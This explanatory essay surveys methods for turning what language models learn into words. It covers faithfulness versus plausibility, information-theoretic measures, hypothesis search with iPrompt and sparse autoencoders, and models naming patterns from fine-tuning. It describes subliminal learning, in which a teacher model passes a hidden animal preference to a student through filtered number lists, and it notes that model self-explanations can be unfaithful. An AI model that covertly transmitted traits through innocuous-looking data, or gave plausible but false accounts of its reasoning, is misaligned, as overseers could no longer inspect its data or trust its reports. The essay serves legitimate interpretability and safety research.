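# How faithfully language models can tell people what they have learned from data, and why this is hard to measure

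## What passes from data to model to reader

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Developers collect a large body of text, called the dataset. An automatic procedure called training then adjusts the model step by step until its predictions fit that text well, so nobody writes the model's rules by hand. The model can learn any regularity that improves its predictions, from spelling to the phrases disappointed customers use.

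People have reasons to want those regularities described in words. A medical researcher may hope that a model has found a pattern in patient records that no doctor has noticed, and a developer may need to know why a model misbehaves. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an early version of the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and that researchers eventually found training data that caused it.

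The trouble is that a trained model holds what it has learned as numbers, and a person needs sentences.

### Weights, activations, text

A model consists of many layers of arithmetic, and its weights are the numbers these layers use to transform their inputs. Training sets the weights, and afterwards they stay fixed. They take up far too little space to be a plain copy of the dataset. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) cites a model whose 8 billion weights take up about 32 gigabytes on disk, while its training text of 15 trillion words and word pieces takes up about 7 terabytes.

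Activations are temporary lists of numbers that the model computes from the text it is given. Each layer computes one list for each position in the text and passes the lists to the next layer. The model turns the last layer's lists into probabilities for the next word. A new text produces new activations from the same weights.

A dataset can influence a model in two ways. Developers can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a thousand labelled film reviews. This changes the model's weights. Or a user can paste the reviews into the prompt, the text that the model receives as input. The weights then do not change, and the reviews affect only the activations, for as long as they remain in the prompt.

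A dataset either shapes a model's weights or sits in its prompt. The weights and prompt together determine the activations, the activations produce text, and the text changes what a reader believes. This whole path is a channel in the engineering sense, like a telephone line.

Each link can fail on its own. A model can fail to learn a pattern that is clear in the data. It can also learn the pattern and still produce text that leaves it out. This happens even when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, as many now do. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) treats the written reasoning as text that describes an internal process but may omit or distort information that influenced the answer.

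Readers can also misjudge how reliable a model's text is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Participants did not see the model's internal confidence, which the researchers computed from the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers. With the models' default explanations, people overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not come with greater accuracy. When the researchers had the models word their explanations to match their internal confidence, people's estimates came closer to the models' actual accuracy. The models tested (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) are old by now, but the tendency to trust longer explanations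 comes from the readers.

### Three questions about one statement

Suppose the text at the end of the chain reads "short reviews get high ratings". Someone could check whether short reviews in the dataset do have high ratings, whether the model gives short reviews high ratings, or whether the reader has understood the text and now has the right expectations about reviews she has not yet seen. Confirming one of these does not settle the other two.

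Statisticians encountered the conflict between the data and the model before language models made it pressing. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, studied Shapley values, a technique from game theory that divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. They fitted a linear formula that uses age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index, to predict whether a person will die within five years. One way of computing Shapley values gave body mass index no credit because the formula never used it. Another, which accounts for correlations among the inputs in the population, gave it credit because it is correlated with inputs the formula does use.

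Neither result is a mistake, and Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on what the explanation is for. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what to change so that this bank's model will approve her. In a test on records from LendingClub, a lending site, the version true to the model picked out the features that, when changed, most lowered the predicted risk of default. A biologist wants to find the genes behind a drug response, whichever model is used. In a simulation where the response depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the version true to the data recovered more of the 40.

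The same holds for sentences about a language model. The developer with the misbehaving model needs to know what is true of the model, but the medical researcher with the patient records wants to know what is true of patients. A faithful account of a model that has learned something false is of little use to her.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible when it convinces people, and faithful when it accurately reflects the model's actual reasoning process. The second term extends naturally to claims about what a model has learned in general. Such a claim is faithful if it is true of what the model has learned or does, even if it is false of the data or sounds unconvincing. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, a text generator trained on explanations that people wrote will produce text that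 sounds like theirs, but nothing in that training makes its output depend on the model under study.

Jacovi and Goldberg regard a plausible but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that she takes to be the program's real grounds. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because if they already understood the model, they would not need the explanation. Asking people to rate explanations therefore measures plausibility. So does comparing explanations with answers that people have marked as correct, since those answers record what a model ought to do.

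Explanations can also improve users' decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in the input to explain its decisions. It highlights random content words when the decision is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and reject the silly ones, and so make better decisions, even though none of the highlights showed how the model reached its answer. The case is far-fetched, but any correlation between how good an explanation looks and how often the model is right will have some of the same effect.

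They argue that faithfulness should be graded by degree, rather than judged as all or nothing, because an explanation simplifies and so must be wrong somewhere. Six years later, researchers still have no agreed scale. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes a collection of indirect tests that rest on different assumptions and can disagree across tasks and models. It calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

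### A constructed example

Suppose a dataset holds 1,000 film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", and two simple rules predict the labels. The sentiment rule predicts "positive" when praise outweighs complaint, and it matches the label on 950 reviews. The length rule predicts "positive" when the review is short, and it matches on 900. The two rules agree on 870 reviews.

Someone fine-tunes a model on this dataset and then records the model's answer for each review. The answers coincide with the length rule on 980 reviews and with the sentiment rule on 870. Since there are only two possible answers, the totals fix the rest of the counts:

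| | Reviews | Labels match sentiment | Labels match length | Model matches sentiment | Model matches length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules agree | 870 | 860 | 860 | 860 | 860 |
| Rules differ | 130 | 90 | 40 | 10 | 120 |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 900 | 870 | 980 |

"It judges sentiment" describes the data better than the alternative does, by 950 to 900, but describes the model worse, by 870 to 980. It is therefore the better explanation for someone who wants to know how the labels came about, but not for someone who wants to know what the model will do with a long, enthusiastic review.

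An ordinary check would probably miss this. A tester who draws reviews at random and uses the sentiment rule to predict the model's answers will be right 87 per cent of the time, which looks respectable. Only the 130 reviews on which the rules differ can distinguish the two accounts, and on those the sentiment rule predicts the model's answer 10 times, or about 8 per cent. The model's accuracy would not reveal the problem either. Based on the counts, it is somewhere between 88 and 92 per cent, and a model that did judge sentiment but made occasional mistakes could score as well.

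Now suppose that the model, when asked, outputs "I look at whether the reviewer liked the film". This explanation is plausible and fits the data, but it is unfaithful. A reader who believes it will misjudge the model on almost exactly the reviews where an accurate explanation would have mattered.

Agreement with the length rule on 980 reviews shows that the model's outputs correlate with length, but not that the model computes length. A model that counted commas might give nearly the same answers. Inferring matching reasoning from matching outputs requires the further assumption that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this assumption as underlying much of the existing work on faithfulness, but they don't endorse it.

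### Why information can only run down the chain

The picture of a channel suggests measuring what passes through it with mutual information, the standard quantity in information theory (the mathematics of communication) for how much one thing reveals about another. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to the field, explains it with playing cards. If the four suits are equally likely, there are 2 bits of uncertainty about a drawn card's suit, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Learning that the card is red leaves two possible suits, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so the colour holds 1 bit of information about the suit. In general, the mutual information I(X; Y) is the uncertainty about X minus the uncertainty that remains once Y is known.

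A theorem called the data processing inequality governs chains. Write D for the dataset, M for the model's internals, T for the text and R for what the reader comes to believe. If each stage depends on the earlier ones only through the stage just before it, then

I(D; R) ≤ I(D; T) ≤ I(D; M).

No later stage can hold more information about the data than an earlier one. The information that M and T jointly hold about D equals what M holds plus whatever T adds once M is known. T adds nothing, because it depends on the data only through M, so the joint information equals what M holds. It also equals what T holds plus whatever M adds once T is known, and that last amount cannot be negative. So M holds at least as much information about D as T does. The same argument shows that the reader holds no more than T.

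Counting the bits at each stage does not show where information is lost, for several reasons.

*Divergence, Entropy, Information* states the theorem for processing "in the absence of additional information sources", but this condition usually fails because the text and the reader both have such sources. A translator model, a second language model that turns the first model's activations into text, has had its own training. If its training text included film reviews, it can produce a true sentence about film reviews without using the activations, and its output may then contain more information about the dataset than the model under study does. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, found that on several common tests a language model that saw only the original input, and not the activations, did as well on average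 as the translation methods or better. A human reader who knows the film business also adds outside information when interpreting the text.

Where the condition does hold, the inequality gives a ceiling and no floor. A translator that wrote "hello" every time would satisfy it perfectly.

Mutual information also does not measure whether a text is true. If a translator always swaps "long" and "short", its text carries exactly as many bits about the data as the correct text would, because anyone who knew of the swap could undo it. But a reader who takes the words at face value forms a false belief.

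Finally, mutual information is hard to measure. It is defined for random quantities, over every outcome that might have occurred, but a developer has only one dataset and one model. Morris and colleagues, who wanted to measure the link from data to weights, concluded that nobody can estimate the required uncertainties from a single instance. They used compression instead. If a piece of training text can be encoded in fewer bits with the model than without it, they count the bits saved as information the model holds about that text. To find the most that a model can store, they trained small models on random strings, which contain nothing to learn except the strings themselves, and increased the amount of data until storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

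That does measure one link, but the result depends on the set-up. A similar experiment in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), in which the models had to memorise random labels, gave about 0.78 bits per weight. More importantly, random strings contain no pattern to learn. Morris and colleagues separate memorising such material from learning about the process that generated the data, and a person would want to hear about what the model learned of that process.

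### What a limited reader can use

The most serious shortcoming of mutual information is that it makes translating activations into text look pointless, since by the inequality this step can only lose information. The measure gives an equally odd result for the step before, in which the model turns a sentence into activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that, under a mild assumption, a model's internal representation of a sentence holds just as much information about the sentence's grammar as the sentence itself, so by this measure the model has contributed nothing. Yet people do learn from translations, and programs can extract grammar more easily from a representation than from raw text.

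Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, trace the oddity to a hidden assumption, that whoever receives the information has unlimited computing power. Their example is a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because with infinite computation one could decrypt them. To anyone who cannot, they are noise. Xu and colleagues therefore fix a set V of the methods of prediction that the receiver is able to use, and define the usable information that X gives about Y as

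I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

Here H_V(Y) is the average surprise when the receiver predicts Y without seeing X, using the best method in V. H_V(Y | X) is the average surprise when she can also use X. If V contains every conceivable method, the formula gives ordinary mutual information. If V contains only straight-line predictions with a fixed spread of error, the result is proportional to the fraction of variance explained.

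Under this definition, computation can create information, so the data processing inequality no longer holds. Decrypting a message, for example, adds no Shannon information but a great deal of usable information. Activations are much like encrypted messages. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation that encodes a property in a highly nonlinear way can hold much information about it, but little that is usable. A good translation of an activation would hold fewer bits than the activation, but a person would still learn more from it.

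Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, apply a related idea to the step from data to model, where the model is the limited observer and the dataset is what it observes. They look for the shortest description of the data that consists of a program that runs within a set time, plus the details the program fails to predict. The length of the program, which they call epiplexity, is the amount of structure the observer can extract, and the details are noise to that observer. Random strings have close to zero epiplexity, however many bits a model might use to memorise them. Epiplexity is therefore closer than storage capacity to a measure of what there is to learn. But it measures only how much structure there is, so it cannot show whether a particular sentence describes that structure correctly.

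Usable information at least gives the three questions a common notation. Let X be the text. If Y is the label of a new review, the formula concerns what the text reveals about the data, and if Y is the model's answer to that review, it concerns what the text reveals about the model. V stands for the reader, but nobody can list the predictions a person can form from a paragraph, so V is a guess. The formula also assumes that the reader uses the best method available to her, but people in the experiments of Steyvers and colleagues did not, because they treated length as a sign of accuracy. To learn what a reader has understood, someone has to test her, for instance on how well she predicts the model's behaviour after seeing an explanation, which researchers call simulatability.

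Researchers hold four competing views on how best to convey a model's knowledge to people. Some want to convey the pattern in the data, so they would have a model propose sentences in ordinary language and keep the one that best predicts the dataset. Others would ask the trained model directly, believing that training can leave a model able to report what it has learned. Those who distrust such answers would translate the model's activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) does this with two models, one that describes an activation in words and another that rebuilds the activation from the description. The fourth view is that models may have learned concepts for which people have no words. If so, people must learn new concepts before any text can convey what the model knows.

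## Explaining a dataset by the sentence that best predicts it

Someone who has learned a pattern in a dataset can predict parts of it that she has not seen. On the first view of how to convey a model's knowledge, we can therefore test a sentence by giving it to a person and asking her to predict the data with its help. The best sentence is the one that improves her predictions most.

This method is appealing because a sentence's score depends only on how well it predicts the data. Nobody needs to trust a model's account of itself or read its activations, and it does not matter which model proposed the sentence or why. A fluent but false sentence leads to wrong predictions and so gets a low score, and anyone can repeat the test on new data. A sentence that passes is useful to the medical researcher who wants to know what is true of patients, even if a model produced it by luck.

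### Learning the prior

In 2020, Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, proposed building machine learning around this test, an approach he called "learning the prior". *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (Barnes, 2021) describes a simplified version. The approach is motivated by the worry that a model can fit its training data perfectly and still make mistakes on other kinds of data.

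In Barnes's example, people want to sort photographs of dogs by breed, and every husky in the labelled photographs happens to be standing on snow. A model could learn that huskies are large, fluffy dogs that look like wolves, or that a photograph with many white pixels in its lower half shows a husky. Both rules fit the labelled photographs equally well, but only the first works for a husky on grass. A person would hardly consider the white-pixel rule, and the proposal is a way to use that judgement.

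Write D for the labelled photographs, x for a photograph, y for its label and z for a text of instructions on how to label. The method searches for the z that maximises

log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z),

where the sum runs over D. Prior(z) is how probable a person finds the instructions before she sees any data. P(y | x, z) is the probability that a person who accepts the instructions gives to the correct label. The whole expression is Bayes' rule in logarithms: up to a constant, it is the log-probability of z after seeing the data. Its practical merit is that nobody has to take in the whole dataset. A person judges the instructions on their own, and then judges one photograph at a time.

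A search needs far more judgements than people can supply, so Barnes has people judge a sample and trains models to imitate them, one for the prior and one for the labels. In practice people would compare two candidates, because asking them for log-probabilities is unreasonable. As the search moves to new candidate texts, people judge some of those too, and the models train again. At the end, people read the winning z and label a sample of the new photographs, including huskies on grass, and a model learns to imitate those labels for the rest. People handle the change from snow to grass by reading z, so the models only ever imitate them on cases like the ones they trained on.

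### What a sentence costs and what it saves

With logarithms to base 2, the formula gives a total in bits, and the best z has the smallest total. Anything to which a person gives probability p adds −log₂ p bits.

Suppose D holds 200 photographs, half of huskies and half of greyhounds. Without instructions, a labeller can only guess, so each label takes 1 bit to encode. We count 5 bits for every word of z, which gives long instructions a low prior probability, and another 10 bits for the snow rule, because a person finds it about a thousand times less plausible. A labeller who follows either the wolf rule or the snow rule gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and the extra detail in the third row raises this to 0.92.

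| Instructions | Cost of z | Cost of the labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 200.0 | 200.0 |
| "Huskies are the fluffy, wolf-like ones" | 30 | 30.4 | 60.4 |
| "Huskies are the fluffy, wolf-like ones with pale eyes" | 45 | 24.1 | 69.1 |
| "Huskies are the ones on snow" | 40 | 30.4 | 70.4 |

The short wolf rule is better here because mentioning the pale eyes adds 15 bits to the explanation and saves only about 6. With 1,000 photographs, it would save about 32 bits and be worth including. The best level of detail therefore depends on the amount of data.

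The snow rule is rejected only because people find it implausible. If it raised the probability of the correct label to 0.95, its labels would take 14.8 bits to encode, its total would drop to 54.8 bits, and it would be chosen. The penalty for implausibility is fixed, whereas a slightly better fit saves more bits with every photograph added. Human judgement can therefore decide between rules that fit equally well, as in Barnes's example, but a slightly better fit will outweigh it if the dataset is large enough.

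Barnes thinks the main difficulty is whether text can carry what a model learns. Written instructions containing everything a vision model has learned about images would be extremely long, and it is unclear how anyone would write useful ones for protein folding. Searching through long texts is also hard because there is no gradient, the signal used in ordinary training to determine which way to adjust each number. She suggests that z could instead be a neural network with notes attached to its parts, such as "this unit detects dog ears". A person could then rely on the ear detector without knowing how it works. But the notes can be wrong. A snow detector labeled "husky detector" would do just as well on the training photographs, and someone would have to notice that it responds to snow even when there are no ears or fur. Barnes calls the scheme more a research proposal than an algorithm.

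### Searching for the sentence with a language model

*iPrompt* (Singh, Morris and colleagues, 2022) implements a search of this kind, with a fixed language model in place of the human labeller. It looks for the fluent string that, when placed in the prompt with each example, gives the correct outputs the highest total log-probability. That total corresponds to the second part of Barnes's formula, and the fluency requirement partly replaces the prior.

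In a dataset of additions, for example, the input "2 5" goes with the output "7". The search first gives the model a few examples and has it complete a phrase such as "To compute the output from the input", which produces candidates like "Combine the numbers", "Return the output" and "Sum in order". It then scores each candidate by how well the model predicts the data with that candidate in the prompt, and keeps the top few. Next it cuts these off at a random point and has the model write new endings, so "Sum" may become "Sum the numbers" or "Sum all inputs". It repeats this process until the scores stop improving.

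This method works only if the correct description leads to the best predictions. Singh and colleagues tested this on four arithmetic tasks by giving several models correct and incorrect descriptions of each task. Small models did badly whatever the description. GPT-J, with 6 billion weights, and the larger GPT-3 were accurate only when the description was correct.

Using GPT-J, they ran the search on three groups of tasks with known answers and checked whether the top sentence contained a suitable keyword. It did for 60 per cent of the arithmetic tasks, and for 37 and 28 per cent of two groups of language tasks. AutoPrompt, an earlier method that swaps single words to improve the score, reached 13, 7 and 8 per cent, and its output was mostly gibberish. Asking the model for the rule reached 3, 1 and 1 per cent. When the search stopped after one round, an average score for how high the first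 correct sentence ranked fell from 0.56 to 0.08 on arithmetic.

They also ran the search with another model on names of chemical compounds, some of them toxic to a particular biological target. The top sentence mentioned toxicity in 67 per cent of runs. When they gave the model no compounds, no sentence mentioned toxicity.

Around the same time, Zhong and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a language model to describe how two collections of text differ. This is another form of the same problem, in which each text's label is the collection it comes from.

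### Hypotheses from large text collections

A language model that proposes sentences after reading a few examples can easily miss a pattern that shows up only across thousands. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) use statistics to find the patterns and a language model only to put them into words. Their method, HypotheSAEs, starts with an embedding of each text, a list of 1,536 numbers that summarises its content. A sparse autoencoder, a small network, learns to rebuild each embedding from a few active units in a large set, and many units each respond to a single recognisable concept. A regression then picks the units that best predict the label, such as how many readers clicked on a headline. A language model compares texts that activate a chosen unit with texts that do not, and describes the difference, for example "mentions being surprised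 or shocked".

The sentence is only a stand-in for the unit, so Movva and colleagues prove a bound on what the substitution can lose. For a label between 0 and 1, let the separation S be the gap between the average label when a feature is present and when it is absent. Then

S(sentence) ≥ S(unit) − δ, where δ = (1 − m) / q.

Here m measures how well the unit and the concept agree, and is the smaller of two shares: how often the unit fires when the concept is in the text, and how often the concept is in the text when the unit fires. The value q is the smaller of the probability that the unit does not fire and the probability that the concept is absent. Suppose a unit separates headlines by 0.2, m is 0.95 and q is 0.9. Then δ is about 0.06, and the sentence must separate them by at least 0.14. If the description is rougher and m falls to 0.8, δ rises to 0.22. This is more than 0.2, so no separation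 is guaranteed, though the sentence may still separate the headlines well.

On headlines, speeches in Congress and restaurant reviews, 45 of this method's 60 hypotheses were statistically significant predictors of the label, compared with at most 24 for any of the three rival methods. It also used a tenth to a hundredth of the computing power of recent methods that rely on language models throughout. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) reports that human raters also found its hypotheses more helpful, though ratings of helpfulness are closer to a measure of plausibility than of truth.

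A hypothesis can predict a label only because it is a proxy for something the researcher already knew about, such as the year of a speech. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) addresses this by including the known variables in the regression, which then selects units that help predict the label even after accounting for those variables.

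None of this shows how many patterns a method misses, because nobody has a full list of the patterns in real headlines. *HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 194 datasets, many of them synthetic, with patterns the researchers planted. In one, colleges admit every student with an A in mathematics and no others. Harder versions add more rules, interactions between rules, irrelevant details or wrong labels, or place the relevant facts within ordinary prose. The score is the share of true features that a method finds, multiplied by how correctly it describes their effects. A method that finds three of four features and describes their effects with an average correctness of 0.8 scores 0.6. The best combination of model and method scored 93.8 per cent in the simplest cases and 38.8 per cent in the hard ones. A language model graded the descriptions of effects, so the exact figures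 depend partly on its judgement, but grading is unlikely to explain so large a drop. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Later benchmarks plant more complicated patterns. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) includes effects that reverse within subgroups or pass through an intermediate variable. It also moves away from a fixed answer list, because a proposal can be valid without matching any planted hypothesis, or can name the right variables but get the direction wrong. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) tests whether models can propose the mechanism behind scientific data. It argues that earlier benchmarks with realistic data generally lack a fully specified mechanism to check answers against.

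### When the scoring model supplies the answer

A sentence's score depends on the model that uses it to make predictions. For the task of naming a country's capital, iPrompt found a sentence beginning "Which city is the capital". GPT-J can use that sentence to predict that France goes with Paris, but only because it learned the capitals in its original training. A reader who knows no geography would learn which question the dataset answers but still couldn't answer it. Likewise, "answer yes if the compound is toxic" correctly describes the chemical data, but it omits which features make a compound toxic, which a chemist would want to know.

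A true description also gets a low score if the scoring model cannot apply the pattern it describes. Singh and colleagues found that the search rarely finds the correct description when the model cannot do the task even with that description. The patterns a model cannot apply may be the ones people most want to hear about.

The iPrompt results on sentiment in film reviews show a further gap between predicting and explaining. On IMDB reviews, GPT-J averaged 66 per cent accuracy with human-written prompts, which ask for the reviewer's opinion, and 88 per cent with prompts from iPrompt. One of the winning prompts, which also beat the comparable human prompts on GPT-3, was "To summarize this review! :". The phrase happened to make the models rank "positive" and "negative" well, but it doesn't mention sentiment, so a person who read it would learn nothing about the labels.

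Researchers can at least measure how much comes from prior knowledge by running the same model without the data. Liu and colleagues did this on real tasks such as detecting deceptive reviews. The model Qwen-2.5-72B labelled 63 per cent of texts correctly using hypotheses it had written from the task description alone, hardly better than the 60 per cent it reached with no hypotheses. With hypotheses drawn from data, it reached 78 per cent. The data must have contributed to the improvement, even if Qwen needed its own knowledge to apply the hypotheses.

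The same comparison contains the best evidence that sentences can replace a trained model. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on each dataset and tested it on texts from a different source than the training data. It scored 77 per cent, about the same as Qwen with its sentences, though the match is less impressive because Qwen is nine times larger. The fine-tuned model scored 85 per cent on texts from the original source, so some of what it learned held only for that source.

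### A trait in the numbers

The strongest case against the view is subliminal learning, which is what Cloud and colleagues (2025) called it when a model learns something from data that no reader would think to mention. Later papers describe and repeat their main experiment.

Researchers give a language model, the teacher, an instruction such as "You love cats. You think about cats all the time." They then ask it to continue a list of numbers such as 378, 232, 489, 550. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter removed 23 to 38 per cent of the answers in the original experiments, and that the researchers drew 10,000 from the rest. A second copy of the same model, the student, trains on these numbers and never sees the instruction. After this training, the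 student often names a cat when asked for its favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) quotes one reply as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

Vo and colleagues repeated the procedure with a teacher that they had fine-tuned to prefer owls. The original model mentioned owls in none of 300 answers to questions about animals, and the first student mentioned them in 55.6 per cent of its answers. They then had each student write the numbers used to train another fresh copy of the original model. After ten such steps, the rate was still 21.1 per cent.

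*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains how a student model can pick up a teacher model's preference for an animal by training on numbers the teacher wrote. The teacher's instruction shifts its activations in a particular direction, which makes it favour the animal in conversation and slightly changes which digits it writes. A student with the same internals as the teacher can fit those digits by acquiring the same shift, and it then acquires the preference too. When Blank and colleagues removed the shift from the teacher but left the instruction in place, students trained on its numbers showed almost none of the preference.

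Knowing that "the writer loves cats" does not help a person guess a single digit of these numbers, so by Barnes's formula the sentence adds bits and saves none. The result changes when the teacher's own model is the scorer. Text that a model writes under an instruction is, on average, most probable to that same model under that same instruction, apart from some distortion by the filter. A search like iPrompt could therefore, in principle, arrive at "You love cats" by scoring digits. In a similar measurement, Blank and colleagues found that adding the shift for a trait to a model's activations improved its predictions of numbers that the same model had written with that trait. Adding OLMo's shifts to OLMo made its predictions of Qwen's numbers worse. Whether the sentence explains the data therefore depends on the reader, and it does not explain the data to people.

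Some of the signal is easy to describe. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's answers. They then built artificial sequences by drawing numbers at those frequencies, ignoring the prompt and the neighbouring numbers. Students trained on these sequences acquired 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect in three versions of a small model, Pythia-160M, and 5 to 36 per cent in four versions of the larger OLMo-1B. A careful analyst could have reported that certain numbers were too common. That report would be true and would help predict the data, but nobody reading it would expect a model that likes elephants. Frequencies don't explain the whole effect, though. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found that shuffling the numbers within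 each answer, which preserves their frequencies, destroyed the effect in the models they used.

*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that a student model can take on a different trait from its teacher's, and that this transfer can be stronger than transfer of the original trait. Even a correct account of how the data was produced, such as "a model that prefers emerald wrote these numbers", could therefore mislead people about what the student learned.

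Researchers still disagree about how common the effect is outside the laboratory. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small add-on to the weights, and only with some sizes of add-on. It vanished when they trained all the weights, but Tang and colleagues obtained it that way in Pythia-160M. They also found transfer between models with different starting weights, which earlier work had suggested was nearly impossible, though the transfer was usually slight. Among students that beat every comparison run, the probability of the animal typically rose by 35 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, and by under 1 point when both starting weights and order of training data differed. One solid case is enough for the argument about sentences, though, and several groups have now reproduced the effect.

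### Scoring against the model's predictions

Defenders of the view reply that if the aim is to learn what a model picked up, we should score sentences by how well they predict the model's outputs rather than the labels. "It likes cats" is useless for predicting the numbers, but it predicts the student's answers about animals very well. The same change would help in the constructed film review example, where the length rule would now score higher than the sentiment rule.

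Singh and colleagues ran a similar experiment on brain scans. They fitted a separate model to each small region of the brain to predict its activity from the words a person heard, then took the 15 words for which each model predicted the most activity. From lists such as "sheet, edges, diameter, strips, cardboard, copper", their search produced one-word categories, including "material" and "color". These categories describe the fitted models, so they describe the brain only as far as the models are right. The researchers had no correct answers to check them against, but neighbouring regions tended to get similar scores for a category even though the method had no information about location.

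The change is a drawback for anyone who, like Barnes, wants human judgement to keep the snow rule out. If the model has learned that rule, a search that scores sentences against the model will return it.

It also leaves open which inputs to give the model. A search over the student's continuations of number lists would again find facts about numbers. The experimenters asked about animals because they had planted the preference themselves. With an unfamiliar model, someone has to guess which questions might reveal what it learned, and a sentence that predicts its answers to a thousand ordinary questions can miss the one subject on which the model has changed.

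A model may not show a trait even when asked the right question. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves, using Qwen's standard opening instruction throughout. When that instruction was present at testing, the student's answers contained "wolf" 50.4 per cent of the time at the most favourable setting. Without it, the rate was 12.9 per cent, compared with 8.9 per cent for the untrained model. When Vo and colleagues questioned their tenth-generation students without the standard instruction, the students never mentioned owls, so no sentence about owls could have improved predictions of their answers. Yet on every question, the students' activations were still shifted in the same direction as those of the owl-loving teachers.

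## Asking a model what its training taught it

Asking a model about its favourite animals can reveal how training on lists of numbers has changed it. People who hold the second view would make this a method by asking trained models what they learned from their data.

Several groups have found fine-tuned models that answer a plain question by naming a pattern that no single training example states. The prompt contains no examples, and the model writes no reasoning before it answers. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning because the evidence was in the training data and is absent from the context (the prompt). It isn't obvious why this works, since fine-tuning rewards a model for predicting its training examples and gives it no practice in describing them.

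### Naming a city from its distances

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about places with code names. One statement gives the distance between Santiago and "City 50337" as 11,800 kilometres. City 50337 is Paris, but none of the statements include that fact. One distance narrows the location to a circle on the globe, a second narrows it to two points, and a third usually leaves only one. The city can therefore be identified from the data, but only by combining examples that the model receives separately. To make the task harder, they added random errors of up to 200 kilometres, rounded the results, and used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away.

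Researchers trained ten models, each on about 5,000 statements for each of five hidden cities: Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. When asked to name a city, the models were correct 56 per cent of the time on average, excluding refusals. They could also use a city's identity to answer a question about food. Given one dish from the hidden city's country and four from nearby countries, they assigned the right dish a probability of 57 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for a random guess.

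When GPT-3.5 was given up to 200 of the statements in its prompt instead of being fine-tuned on them, it did no better than the baseline. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned models probably worked out the cities during training rather than by recalling examples when asked. The comparison is uneven because fine-tuning used thousands of statements, but increasing the number in the prompt from 10 to 200 made little difference.

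Two features of the experiment made success easier. First, the model's standing instructions, in both training and testing, described a company that gives cities code numbers and an assistant with access to their real names. This gave the model a strong hint about what kind of answer to give. Second, the cities were all famous. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell London from Paris, but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. The answers drifted towards what had appeared most often in its earlier training data, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to learn something new about a dataset.

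### Following a rule without stating it

In another task, Treutlein and colleagues gave 19 arithmetic functions random six-letter names and trained GPT-3.5 to predict their outputs. They then asked it to define each function in a line of code. For x − 1, the model was right about 65 per cent of the time. For x + 5, it showed no sign of success and often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3. Models in a separate run could define x + 883, so large numbers were not the obstacle. The researchers list possible causes, such as the random names or noise, but do not settle on one.

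The researchers also tried a version without names. Each training example showed three inputs and outputs from one of two functions, and nothing indicated that there were two. The models learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly, but they did poorly, though better than the baseline, at picking the two functions from a list of five. So a model can follow a rule very well and still be unable to say what it is. Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) studied the same problem with classification rules. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) cites their work as evidence that models can "sometimes" articulate the rules they learn.

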